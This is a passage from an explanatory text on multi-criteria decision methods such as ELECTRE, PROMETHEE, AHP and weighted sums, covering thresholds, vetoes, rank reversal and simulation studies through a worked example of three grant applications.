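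Outranking relations can also form a cycle. Suppose three equally weighted criteria rank three options as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Then two criteria favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X. ELECTRE I treats the options in a cycle as equivalent. Figueira and colleagues accept that this is open to criticism, and a later version, ELECTRE IS, handles cycles differently.

A veto in these comparisons depends on how far one project scores below the other, not on whether it meets a minimum standard. A's score of 10 on criterion 3 prevents it from outranking B, but the veto doesn't apply against C, which scored only 20. A fails to outrank C because it lacks a majority. If all the projects scored very low on criterion 3, the veto would never apply.

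A veto works like a minimum standard in ELECTRE TRI, which sorts options into classes by comparing them with fixed profiles. Suppose a project is "fundable" if it outranks a profile that scores 55 on every criterion, with a concordance level of 0.7 and a veto threshold of 40. All three projects reach the concordance level. But A is 45 points below the profile on criterion 3, so the veto excludes it, while C is only 35 points below and passes. No project that scores under 15 on any criterion could be fundable.

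ELECTRE III, which ranks options, replaces the yes-or-no tests with degrees. Each criterion has an indifference threshold q and a larger preference threshold p. If b leads a by no more than q, the criterion still fully supports the claim that a is at least as good as b. Its support then falls in a straight line to zero at p. Discordance d on that criterion rises in a straight line from 0 at p to 1 at the veto threshold v. The credibility of the claim is

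σ(a, b) = c(a, b) · Π (1 − d) / (1 − c(a, b))

where the product includes only the criteria whose discordance is greater than the concordance. If there are none, the credibility equals the concordance.

With thresholds of q = 10, p = 20 and v = 60 for the three projects, the concordance for A over B is still 0.7. B's lead of 55 on criterion 3 gives a discordance of 35/40, or 0.875, which cuts the credibility to 0.7 × 0.125/0.3 = 0.29. For B over A, criterion 3 counts at full weight and criterion 2 at half weight, because A's lead of 15 on criterion 2 is halfway between q and p. The concordance is 0.45, and A's lead of 35 on criterion 1 does not create enough discordance to reduce it. "B is at least as good as A" is therefore more credible than the reverse, at 0.45 against 0.29, although A has the larger majority.

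To turn the credibilities into a ranking, the analyst builds one ranking from the top by repeatedly picking the best remaining options, and another from the bottom by repeatedly picking the worst. The final ranking keeps only the parts where the two agree, so some pairs may stay incomparable. This step can also produce irregular results when the list of options changes (see the next section).

### PROMETHEE

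Brans and Vincke (1985), in *A Preference Ranking Organisation Method*, wanted a method that was as easy as possible for decision-makers to understand. Their method, PROMETHEE, has no concordance level, veto or kernel. For each criterion, the decision-maker chooses a preference function P, which converts one option's lead over another into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. The degree is 0 if the option is level or behind. Brans, Vincke and Mareschal (1986), in *How to select and how to rank projects*, offer six functions, listed here under their current common names.

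| Function | Degree of preference for a lead of d | Set by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 for any lead | nothing |
| U-shape | 0 up to q, then 1 | q |
| V-shape | d/p up to p, then 1 | p |
| Level | 0 up to q, ½ up to p, then 1 | q and p |
| Linear | 0 up to q, (d − q)/(p − q) up to p, then 1 | q and p |
| Gaussian | 1 − exp(−d²/2s²) | s |

The analyst then works out how strongly each option is preferred to each other one, as a weighted average over the criteria:

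π(a, b) = Σ w · P(a, b)

An option's positive flow is its average preference over the other n − 1 options, and its negative flow is their average preference over it. The net flow is the difference:

φ⁺(a) = Σ π(a, b) / (n − 1)

φ⁻(a) = Σ π(b, a) / (n − 1)

φ(a) = φ⁺(a) − φ⁻(a)

The table shows the results for the three projects with the usual function, which counts any lead in full.

| Project | Over A | Over B | Over C | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
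|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow, so C wins, although it has the lowest weighted sum of the raw scores.

PROMETHEE I compares options on the two flows separately. One option ranks above another only if at least one flow favours it and neither favours the other option. If the flows disagree, the two options are incomparable. Brans and Mareschal, in *PROMETHEE Methods*, recommend looking at the results of both PROMETHEE I and PROMETHEE II, because the net flow loses information. With the usual function and no tied scores, however, each option's positive and negative flows add up to 1, so the flows can't disagree and PROMETHEE I gives the same complete ranking as PROMETHEE II.

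Brans and colleagues illustrate the difference with six hydroelectric projects and six equally weighted criteria. PROMETHEE II ranks one project second and another last, but the two are incomparable under PROMETHEE I. Brans and colleagues take this as a sign that the stations have very different profiles, which they do, but the evidence in the last project's favour is slight. Its negative flow is 1.83 against 1.90 for the other, while its positive flow is only 1.10 against 1.98 (these flows are sums of preferences, not divided by n − 1). PROMETHEE I has no indifference threshold for the flows, so this small advantage in negative flow is enough to prevent a ranking.

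Roy notes that PROMETHEE's relations are not outranking relations in the strict sense, though outranking inspired them. PROMETHEE II also differs from ELECTRE in that its net flow is a weighted sum. Brans and Mareschal show that it equals Σ wⱼφⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and φⱼ is the net flow an option would have if j were the only criterion. A lead on one criterion can therefore compensate for a deficit on another, and the preference function determines how much each lead or deficit contributes to the sum.

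### When the size of a lead can be ignored

The usual function discards everything except the order of the options on each criterion. Mareschal (2015), in *Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation*, shows that PROMETHEE II is then equivalent to the Borda count, which scores candidates by their positions on the ballots. If R̄ is an option's weighted average position across the criteria,

φ = (n + 1 − 2R̄) / (n − 1)

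C is second, first and second on the three criteria, so its average position is 1.7 and its net flow is (4 − 3.4)/2 = 0.3, as in the table.

C beats A because it leads by 5 points on criterion 2 and 10 on criterion 3, and those two criteria together outweigh criterion 1, where A leads by 30. If A's score on criterion 2 rose from 80 to 86, A would overtake C on that criterion and win overall, with a net flow of 0.4 against 0, although its weighted sum of raw scores would rise by only 1.8 points.

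Ignoring the size of the leads is sensible when the scores contain no reliable information about it, for example when a panel has only ranked the projects or judged them on a scale of a few words. Mareschal (2018), in *Preference functions and thresholds*, recommends the usual function for criteria with at most five levels that people see as clearly different. The number of USB-C ports on a laptop could be one such criterion, since one more port is a big improvement. For prices and other continuous measurements, Mareschal recommends the V-shape or linear function.

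Reviewers' scores from 0 to 100 are harder to classify. If reviewers can't reliably tell an 80 from an 85, that is a reason to ignore small leads, but the usual function counts them in full. It replaces the questionable assumption that a 30-point lead is six times as important as a 5-point lead with the assumption that the two are equally important, which is surely worse for these scores.

### When PROMETHEE II is a weighted sum of the scores

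At the opposite extreme, the degree of preference equals one option's lead over the other in normalised scores, and PROMETHEE II then ranks the options exactly as the weighted sum does.

To prove this, write v for an option's normalised score on a criterion, V for its weighted sum and V̄ for the average weighted sum of all n options. If a leads b on a criterion, the preference for a over b is v(a) − v(b) and the preference for b over a is 0. If b leads, the roles are exchanged. In either case,

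P(a, b) − P(b, a) = v(a) − v(b)

Multiplying by the weights and adding up the criteria gives

π(a, b) − π(b, a) = V(a) − V(b)

The net flow of a is the sum of these differences over all the other options, divided by n − 1. Including a itself in the sum makes no difference, because V(a) − V(a) is 0. Over all n options the differences add up to nV(a) − nV̄, so

φ(a) = n/(n − 1) · (V(a) − V̄)

Because n and V̄ are the same for every option, net flow ranks the options in the same order as the weighted sum. With the raw scores divided by 100, A's weighted sum is 0.67 and the average is 0.638, so A's net flow is 1.5 × (0.67 − 0.638), or about 0.05.

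Mareschal's version of the proof uses the V-shape function and gives each criterion a preference threshold p at least as large as the biggest difference between any two options on that criterion. Each criterion's score is then multiplied by w/p, where w is the criterion's weight, so the thresholds help set the exchange rates between criteria. If all the thresholds are equal, the result is the ordinary weighted sum. Setting each threshold to the range of scores on its criterion, for example, has the same effect as min-max normalisation.

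This qualifies Brans and Mareschal's claim that a good method must completely remove the effects of scale. An analyst who switches a PROMETHEE criterion from pounds to pence can convert the thresholds and get the same ranking. But someone still has to decide how many pounds count as much as a given number of decibels, and in this case setting the thresholds is part of that decision.

The proof also matters for interpreting comparisons between methods. Hajkowicz and Higgins (2008) defined preference in just this way in *A comparison of multiple criteria analysis techniques for water resource management*, so their PROMETHEE II and weighted-sum rankings had to agree.

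Many other results are possible between the two extremes. The next table shows the PROMETHEE II results for the same scores and weights under five preference settings, each used for all three criteria.

| What a lead is worth | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any lead | 0.100 | −0.400 | 0.300 | C, A, B |
| 0 up to 10 points, then 1 | 0.400 | −0.200 | −0.200 | A, then B and C tied |
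| rises from 0 at 20 points to 1 at 50 | 0.017 | 0.175 | −0.192 | B, A, C |
| rises from 0 at no lead to 1 at 100 points | 0.048 | 0.018 | −0.065 | A, B, C |
| rises from 0 at no lead to 1 at the column's range | 0.269 | −0.218 | −0.051 | A, C, B |

Each project comes first under at least one setting, so a report that names only PROMETHEE II as its method omits the information that determines the winner here. In this example, the last two settings are more like a weighted sum than like the first setting, although all five are called PROMETHEE II. In the second row, B and C tie on net flow, but PROMETHEE I treats them as incomparable because B has higher positive and negative flows than C.

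Brans and colleagues tested how much small errors in the thresholds affect rankings. They randomly changed the thresholds in 21 problems by up to 20% and compared the new rankings with the original ones. With the linear function, the average Spearman correlation was 0.984 for PROMETHEE and between 0.935 and 0.951 for ELECTRE III. With the level function, which jumps at each threshold, it was 0.945 for PROMETHEE and 0.910 for ELECTRE III. The number of options and criteria had little effect, but rankings were less stable when the criteria conflicted or when many differences between options were close to a threshold.

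These results are reassuring for an analyst who isn't sure whether a threshold should be 10 or 11. They don't cover the choice between preference functions or larger disagreements, such as whether a threshold should be 10 or 20. The average correlations also don't show how often the top option changed. *Recent developments in sensitivity analysis for PROMETHEE methods* (Flachs and De Smet, 2026) presents newer work on stability.

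### What thresholds and vetoes mean

Value theorists object that these parameters have no clear meaning as preferences. In value theory, an analyst can check a weight by asking about another trade-off, but it is less obvious what a funder would have to believe for the right concordance level to be 0.7 rather than 0.6. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, acknowledges a related complaint that outranking methods are not derived from axioms, or explicit assumptions about preferences. Roy introduced ELECTRE I on a more or less ad hoc basis, and later methods extended it.

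Even thresholds that sound clear can have odd consequences. Mareschal uses the price of a laptop to explain how to set them. A difference of €6 is negligible and one of €500 is huge, and after some questioning the buyer might settle on an indifference threshold of €25 and a preference threshold of €100. But the method then treats a price difference of €700 the same as one of €100, which few buyers would accept.

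Defenders of outranking reply that the objection assumes preferences that often don't exist. Brans and Mareschal doubt that people make all their decisions with a utility function "defined somewhere in our brains". Roy argues that it makes no sense to estimate the "real value" of a weight or threshold when the decision-maker is an institution, or a person with vague opinions. He sees the parameters as a way of constructing a view, and thinks the analyst should choose values that the people involved can accept. He adds that leaving out thresholds sets them to zero, which is often more arbitrary than a rough estimate. Describing the uncertainty with probability distributions instead, he argues, would require equally arbitrary assumptions about their shape.

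The point about zero is convincing. The first two rows of the PROMETHEE table differ only in whether leads of up to 10 points count, and treating a 5-point lead between reviewers' scores as decisive is hard to defend. But the reply shows only that every method needs judgements of this kind, not that people can make them sensibly in ELECTRE or PROMETHEE.

In ELECTRE I, at least, a decision-maker can understand what the parameters mean. Bouyssou points out that the exact weights and concordance level don't matter as long as the same groups of criteria form a majority. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a level of 0.6, any two criteria form a majority. At 0.7, criteria 2 and 3 no longer do, so every majority must include criterion 1. The funder therefore only has to say whether criteria 2 and 3 together should be able to outweigh criterion 1. This gets harder with more criteria, since ten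 criteria can form 1,023 groups.

Bouyssou suggests a similar procedure for vetoes. The analyst describes a project that is better than another on every criterion except one, on which it is far worse. If the funder won't accept that the first project is at least as good, the analyst narrows the gap until the funder does. The veto threshold is slightly larger than the gap at that point.

According to Bouyssou, researchers have also supplied axioms for outranking since Roy's first proposal, and these show how far the methods rely on order and limit compensation. An analyst can learn from the axioms what a method assumes, though a funder may still reject those assumptions. The objection remains stronger against preference functions that rise between two thresholds, as in PROMETHEE. A lead that earns a preference of 0.5 counts as much as a full preference on a criterion with half the weight,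 and it isn't clear what experience would help someone judge whether that is right.

Roy suggests trying many plausible combinations of parameters and reporting the conclusions that hold up. Figueira and colleagues call a conclusion robust if no combination in the chosen range clearly contradicts it. C's place on the shortlist can depend on the indifference threshold. In the ELECTRE I table, which has no such threshold, C is in the kernel at both concordance levels, with or without a veto. But if leads of up to 10 points don't count and the concordance level is 0.7 with no veto, A outranks both other projects and is alone in the kernel. The funder would learn more by asking the reviewers how accurate their scores are than by debating whether to use ELECTRE or PROMETHEE.

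## Rankings that change when an option is added or removed

Testing many thresholds on the same three projects assumes that the list of projects is final. In practice, applicants arrive late or withdraw, and with many methods this can change the order of the other projects, which is called rank reversal.

### A last-placed project that changes the winner

Under the weighted sum with maximum normalisation, B wins with 0.789, ahead of A with 0.729 and C with 0.672. Adding a fourth project, D, with scores of 10, 10 and 100 changes the results to 0.712 for A, 0.684 for B, 0.640 for C and 0.375 for D. D is last by a wide margin, but A has replaced B as the winner, even though the weights and their original scores have not changed.

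A moves ahead of B because the new option raises the maximum on criterion 3 from 65 to 100, which lowers the value of a point there from 0.3/65 to 0.3/100. B's 55-point lead over A on that criterion was worth 0.254 and is now worth 0.165, less than the 0.193 that A's leads on the other two criteria are still worth together. Any new option scoring above 85.5 on criterion 3 would put A ahead of B, however low its scores on the other criteria.

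A scale fixed in advance, as in SPOTIS, prevents this. On a scale from 0 to 100, A gets 67 and B gets 65, with or without D, because each total depends only on that project's own scores. Fixing the maxima at 100, 85 and 65 would also keep the order stable, but with B in first place, so stability doesn't establish which ranking is right.

The method determines which added options can change the order of the existing ones. The table shows the order of A, B and C after adding D or one of two other projects, E and F. The added project ranks last under every method listed.

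| Method | No newcomer | D (10, 10, 100) | E (10, 10, 10) | F (90, 10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fixed scale | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Weighted product | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Weighted sum, maximum | B, A, C | A, B, C | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Weighted sum, min-max | A, C, B | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Weighted sum, sum | B, A, C | B, A, C | B, A, C | B, A, C |
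| TOPSIS, raw scores | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| PROMETHEE II, usual function | C, A, B | C, A, B | C, A, B | A, C, B |

Every other project dominates E, yet adding E moves B from last place to first under min-max normalisation. Without E, B's scores of 65 on criteria 1 and 2 are the lowest, so they normalise to zero. E lowers both minima to 10, which raises B's normalised scores to 0.61 and 0.73. If E had been among the original applications, removing it as a dominated option would have made B lose the grant. Adding E or F doesn't change the ranking under maximum normalisation, because a dominated project can't set a new maximum.

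The TOPSIS row uses raw scores on a fixed scale, but E still changes the winner because it becomes the new worst point. A stable TOPSIS ranking needs fixed ideal and worst points as well as a fixed scale. PROMETHEE II with the usual function needs no normalisation and has no reference points, yet F changes its winner. On criterion 1, which has the largest weight, F's 90 falls between A's 100 and C's 70, so A gains a win and C gains a loss.

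The weighted product never reorders the existing options when one is added or removed, because the order of any two options depends only on the ratios between their scores. Sum normalisation gives the same order in all four columns only by chance.

### The dispute over AHP

The first published example of rank reversal concerned AHP, which normalises scores by their sum. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of the best option could make that option lose. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, give the example's numbers as Dyer later presented them, with three equally weighted criteria.

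| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | AHP score | Score after adding the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Copy of Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.289 |

The copy raises the total from 11 to 20 on criterion 1 and from 18 to 27 on criterion 3, but only from 11 to 12 on criterion 2. A point therefore loses much more of its value on criteria 1 and 3, where Y is strong, than on criterion 2, where X is strongest.

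Belton and Gear proposed dividing each column by its maximum instead. In their example every maximum is 9 with or without the copy, so Y stays ahead of X by 0.704 to 0.667. Saaty and Vargas (1984), in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, replied with a case in which the new procedure also reversed a ranking, as it does when Project D is added. According to *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018), Belton and Gear answered in 1985 that their critics had misunderstood the procedure, because the weights have to change with the normalisation. For the three projects, this means multiplying the weight of criterion 3 by 100/65 when D is added. A, B and C then keep their old scores, and B still ranks first.

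With that amendment the procedure works, because it keeps the exchange rates between criteria constant. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) also proposes linking the weights to the normalisation. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* lists maximum normalisation among the scales that don't depend on the set of options, but this is true only if the analyst keeps the old maximum when a new option exceeds it.

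Saaty, who invented AHP, also argued that some reversals are legitimate. *Rank Preservation and Reversal in Decision Making* (Saaty, 2015) points out that no theorem requires a ranking to stay the same when options are added, and that people sometimes do change their order of preference. *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) holds that copies and near copies of an option can and should reverse rankings in some cases. For example, a funder who wants a varied set of projects might reasonably value B less after receiving a second application just like it.

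That is a good reason to let preferences depend on the available options, but a poor defence of sum normalisation. One copy is enough to make Y lose, whereas A overtakes B in the sum-normalised running example only after the funder has received 17 copies of B, and no decision-maker chose either number. A funder who cares about variety could make it a criterion and say how much it matters.

Other defenders of AHP objected that an exact copy isn't a real alternative. Dyer answered with a near copy of Y that scores 8, 1 and 8. X still overtakes Y, by 0.370 to 0.301. Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argues that researchers should ignore Belton and Gear's example because AHP's priorities are only estimates of what a person thinks. The priorities are estimates, but the reversal also occurs when the numbers are exact, so uncertainty can't cause it.

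Saaty eventually offered two versions of AHP. The distributive mode divides each option's score by the sum of all the options' scores and allows rank reversals, while the ideal mode divides by the best option's score. Other researchers developed a multiplicative AHP, which combines ratios as the weighted product does and avoids these reversals.

Removing a criterion can also reverse a ranking, even if all the options score the same on that criterion. Suppose four criteria have weights in the ratio 4 : 3 : 3 : 1, all options score the same on the fourth, and the analyst treats criteria 3 and 4 as a group. On raw scores, option A beats option B. If the analyst drops criterion 4 and gives its weight to criterion 3 so that the group keeps its total, the ratio becomes 4 : 3 : 4 and B wins by 65 to 61.8. The order would not have changed if the analyst had shared the weight among all the remaining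 criteria in proportion to their existing weights.

Of the 130 articles on rank reversal that Aires and Ferreira reviewed, 99 dealt with AHP and three with TOPSIS. This imbalance reflects which method the debate began with more than which methods are prone to reversals. Some authors use "rank reversal" differently. Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, count a reversal whenever the calculated priorities put one option below another that the person had judged to be worse. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, every strict ranking contains at least one such reversal.

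### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

Some reversals are unavoidable for methods that use only the order of the options on each criterion. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the underlying theorem in 1951 for elections with at least three candidates. With criteria in place of voters, it shows that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the order of the options on each criterion.
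- If one option is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher.
- The order of two options depends only on how each criterion orders those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single criterion decides every comparison in which it favours one option over another.

Unequal weights don't help, because Arrow's conditions don't require the criteria to count equally. Each method must still fail at least one of his requirements. A weighted majority vote between pairs, as in ELECTRE I without a veto, satisfies independence but can produce cycles. PROMETHEE II with the usual function always gives a complete ranking but violates independence, which is how F could move A above C. Ranking the projects on criterion 1 and using the others only to break ties makes criterion 1 a dictator.

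A method can avoid the theorem's impossibility result by using more information than the order of the scores. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how far apart the options score on each criterion is not enough. If points on different criteria can't be compared, the analyst can stretch either scale freely, and the impossibility remains. A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between points on different criteria. A weighted product needs a meaningful zero on each criterion, so that ratios make sense. A rule that ranks each option by its worst score needs a common scale on which a 40 for cost is as bad as a 40 for safety.

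The funder can set the exchange rates between criteria directly, for example through swing weights with fixed ranges. If the analyst instead normalises by the scores in the table and leaves the weights unchanged, the rates depend partly on the other projects in the table, so adding or removing one of them can change how A and B rank against each other.

### Three tests of consistency

Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, wanted to evaluate methods without knowing which option is really best. They proposed three tests of whether a method is consistent with itself:

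- **Replacement.** If a worse option replaces one that did not win, the winner should stay the same.
- **Transitivity.** If the analyst applies the method to each pair of options separately, the results should not form a cycle.
- **Rebuilding.** A ranking assembled from those separate pairs should match the ranking from the full table.

The min-max weighted sum of the three projects passes the transitivity test but fails the rebuilding test. When only two projects are compared, min-max scaling gives the better one on each criterion a 1 and the worse one a 0, however small the gap. Each project's weighted sum is then the total weight of the criteria on which it is better, which is the same weighted vote as in ELECTRE I. C beats A and both beat B, so the pairwise comparisons give the order C, A, B, but the full table gives A, C, B.

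Wang and Triantaphyllou applied the tests to ELECTRE III and to ELECTRE II, which uses strong and weak outranking relations. One of their examples is a choice among five sites for a wastewater treatment plant in Ireland, scored on seven criteria. ELECTRE II ranked site 2 first and site 5 second. When the researchers lowered site 3's score by one point on every criterion, sites 2 and 5 tied for first.

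The change came from the ranking built from the bottom up. Site 2 had ranked above site 5 because it outranked site 3, which was level with site 5. After site 3 dropped to a lower level, outranking it no longer lifted site 2 above site 5. The direct comparison between sites 2 and 5 did not change.

Wang and Triantaphyllou then tested ten published applications of the two methods. Six failed the replacement test and nine failed transitivity. The one that passed transitivity was the only one they could test for rebuilding, and it failed that test. They also generated 10,000 random problems for each of several hundred combinations of method, number of options and number of criteria. Failure rates on the replacement test stayed below 20% for ELECTRE II and 25% for ELECTRE III, and usually rose with the number of options. With seven or nine options and certain numbers of criteria, almost no problem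 passed the transitivity test.

The replacement results are hard to interpret. The test tried only one random replacement in each simulated problem, so it missed some problems that would have failed with a different one. It also counted any change in the group of top options as a failure, including a tie such as the one between sites 2 and 5, although a funder with one grant would care much more about a new outright winner.

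Figueira and Roy (2009), in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives..."*, accepted that the study had found limitations of ELECTRE but interpreted them according to a "different philosophy". According to the summary in *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025), Figueira and Roy hold that instability reflects how little purely ordinal data can establish about the order of the options. In their view, a method can't be wrong for missing a true ranking, because decision aiding doesn't uncover one that existed beforehand.

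This is persuasive for the transitivity test, because when majorities of criteria form a cycle, a method that reports the cycle describes the data accurately. It is less persuasive for the replacement test, which doesn't assume a true ranking. B's applicants could fairly object to losing because someone else's proposal got worse. Wang and Triantaphyllou also warn that people could manipulate such rankings. For example, A's supporters could win the grant by persuading somebody to submit Project D.

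A reversal can still be a useful warning that two options are nearly tied. Wang and Triantaphyllou found that irregularities tend to occur when the options are very close. But a reversal can also occur when the scores are far apart. Before E is added, B's min-max score is 0.300 and A's is 0.625, yet adding E puts B in first place.

### How common reversals are in published examples

Cabral and colleagues wrote software to run the three tests and applied it to 27 worked examples from papers on 20 methods. They followed each paper's own normalisation and settings, and where a paper left a step unclear, they worked backwards from its published results. The inventors had chosen most of these examples to demonstrate their own methods, so critics had not designed them to make the methods fail.

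| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 26 | 1 |
| Transitivity | 23 | 4 |
| Rebuilding from pairs | 14 | 13 |

The four examples with cycles also failed rebuilding, since a cycle can't give a unique ranking. The other nine failures came from examples whose pairwise rankings were transitive. Cabral and colleagues explain that many methods calculate their normalisation or reference points from every option in the table, so scoring two options alone can put them in a different order from scoring them with the rest. The min-max example above fails for the same reason.

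The replacement test was mild. The software worsened one losing option at a time, by a random amount on each criterion that was no larger than the option's gap to the one ranked just below. For the last-placed option, the limit was the median of those gaps. The software never added an option. The min-max ranking of the three projects would pass this test every time, because no change within these limits is large enough to displace A. Adding E, however, puts B first. The 26 passes therefore show that the winners survive modest changes to weaker options, but they give little assurance about adding late applications.

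The rebuilding test errs in the other direction because it cuts the table down to two rows. That is about the most drastic change an analyst can make, and real decisions rarely involve anything like it. The 13 failures show that these rankings depend on which options are in the table, but they don't show how often an ordinary addition or withdrawal would change the winner.

Cabral and colleagues' results differ from the six failures in Wang and Triantaphyllou's ten cases partly because the two studies covered different methods. The methods Cabral and colleagues name, such as TOPSIS, VIKOR and EDAS, all give each option a score, while the earlier study covered only ELECTRE. The two studies also worsened the options in different ways.

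A method can pass the replacement test and still be inconsistent elsewhere in the ranking. Cabral and colleagues used TOPSIS to rank nine cryptocurrencies, and bitcoin kept first place after every replacement. But when they compared the coins in pairs, BNB beat litecoin, litecoin beat ether and ether beat BNB. This was one cycle out of a possible 30, and it appeared whether they calculated the criteria over 7 days or 15. It would matter only to an investor choosing a coin besides bitcoin.

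In *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal*, Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024) simulated 30 versions of 12 methods, deleted an option and compared the order of the others before and after. They counted reversals separately from cases in which two options became tied or an existing tie broke, a distinction that would have made the ELECTRE results easier to interpret.

The effect depended on the rank of the deleted option. In methods that work from pairwise comparisons, deleting the first or last option was less likely to change the order of the others than deleting one from the middle, while in methods that work from scores on each criterion, it was more likely to. The scoring methods probably behave this way because the top and bottom options more often have the highest or lowest score on a criterion, so removing them changes the scale. These options are also the most likely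 to disappear in practice, because winners withdraw and analysts eliminate weak candidates early. If the winner drops out, a funder using a scoring method should check whether recalculating the scores changes the order of the remaining projects before offering the grant to the runner-up.

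## Simulations that run several methods on the same data

Researchers mostly use simulation to find out how often methods disagree. They fill a performance table with random scores, usually spread evenly between 0 and 1, and either draw the weights at random or make them all equal. Then they run each method on the table, record whether the top options match or how closely the rankings correlate, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of tables. Simulation lets them change the number of options or criteria while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with a set of real decisions.

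### A case small enough to solve exactly

With two options and three criteria, an analyst can calculate by hand how often two methods disagree. Suppose the criteria have equal weights and the scores are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. One method is the weighted sum. The other picks the option that scores higher on at least two criteria, as PROMETHEE II does here with the usual preference function.

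The two rules disagree when an option leads on two criteria but trails on the third by more than both leads combined. If g is the gap on one criterion as a share of the scale, its density is 2(1 − g). In tables where neither option leads on all three criteria, the chance of disagreement is therefore

∫∫ 4(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − a − b)² da db = 19/90

where a and b are the two leads and the integral covers all cases with a + b below 1. In the other quarter of tables one option dominates, so the rules must agree. The overall rate is 3/4 × 19/90, or 15.8%.

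These disagreements matter less than their frequency suggests. The two options' weighted sums differ by 19 points on average across all tables, but by 7.3 points in the tables where the rules disagree. For example, if the criteria have equal weights, project A leads project B by 35 and 15 points on two criteria and trails by 55 on the third. The majority rule therefore picks A, while the weighted sum picks B by 65 to 63.3.

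### How often the winner changes

Buede and Maxwell (1995), in *Rank disagreement*, compared only the top-ranked options. They took value theory as the standard and tested four other methods against it: AHP, TOPSIS, percentaging and Yager's fuzzy rule. AHP very often picked the same option as value theory. TOPSIS and percentaging did so noticeably less often, and the fuzzy rule least often. Buede and Maxwell concluded that structuring the problem and asking people for weights probably matter more than choosing between value theory and AHP, but the results made them concerned about the other three methods.

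In Lund's simulation from the previous year, a weighted sum and its AHP-style counterpart picked different winners in 4% to 13% of cases, which suggests how often "very often" might be.

Choo, Schoner and Wedley (1997) replied to Buede and Maxwell that two modified forms of AHP, referenced AHP and linking pin AHP, would have agreed with value theory every time. Both forms tie the criteria weights to the scale of the scores, so normalising the scores doesn't change the exchange rates between criteria. This suggests that ordinary AHP differed from value theory in the simulation because its weights weren't tied to that scale, not because it combines scores differently.

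*Multi-attribute decision making* (Zanakis, Solomon and colleagues, 1998) compared eight methods on twelve measures of similarity. Four were versions of AHP, which combined two scales for the pairwise comparisons with two ways of turning the comparisons into priorities. The others were the weighted sum, the weighted product, TOPSIS and ELECTRE. The AHP versions behaved alike and were closer to the weighted sum than any other method was. The weighted product was further away, and ELECTRE was furthest.

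ELECTRE agreed with the weighted sum more closely on the top option than on the rest of the ranking. The whole-ranking results would therefore have overstated the disagreement for a funder with only one grant to award. Zanakis and colleagues also caution that they had to adapt ELECTRE to an ordinary table of scores, so the simulation didn't use its ability to handle ordinal or imprecise information.

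### Whether more options mean more disagreement

Zanakis and colleagues found that final rankings differed more between methods when there were many options. Leoneti (2016), in *Considerations Regarding the Choice of Ranking Multiple Criteria Decision Making Methods*, cites a 2002 study by Yeh with the same finding. Several later simulations found the opposite. Ciardiello and Genovese (2023), in *A comparison between TOPSIS and SAW methods*, used 50 random tables of each size, with 25 to 100 options and three, six or nine criteria. The Spearman correlation between TOPSIS and the weighted sum rose with the number of options.

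Most of this conflict comes from comparing different measures. Ciardiello and Genovese also calculated the share of options that held exactly the same position in both rankings, and for standard TOPSIS that share fell as the number of options grew. With more options, neighbours in the ranking have closer scores and swap places more easily, but each swap lowers the correlation by less. Suppose two rankings of 100 options differ only in that first and second place are swapped, third and fourth are swapped, and so on to the end. No option keeps its position and the winner is different, yet Spearman's coefficient is 0.9994.

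The rising correlations are therefore weak evidence that the methods choose the same winner. Ciardiello and Genovese found that the trends were less clear for the top-ranked options than for whole rankings. When they used a version of TOPSIS that counts only the largest gap to each reference point, the two methods agreed on the winner less often as options were added to tables with three criteria.

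The number of criteria has a more consistent effect. In the same study, the correlation between standard TOPSIS and the weighted sum fell as the number of criteria rose. Ciardiello and Genovese report that Zamani-Sabzi and colleagues found the same effect for fuzzy methods in 2016, with up to 15 options and criteria. Leoneti reports that Zanakis and colleagues also found it for TOPSIS, but that the number of criteria made little difference to AHP, ELECTRE or the weighted product.

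Dominance explains part of the effect. If ten options have independent random scores, an average of 2.9 are undominated with two criteria, 5.1 with three, 6.9 with four and 8.1 with five, so more criteria leave more options that a reasonable method could put first. Dominance also makes high correlations between methods' rankings less impressive when there are many options. With 100 such options and three criteria, only about 14 are undominated on average, so most of the options being ranked should never come first.

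### Disagreements caused by normalisation

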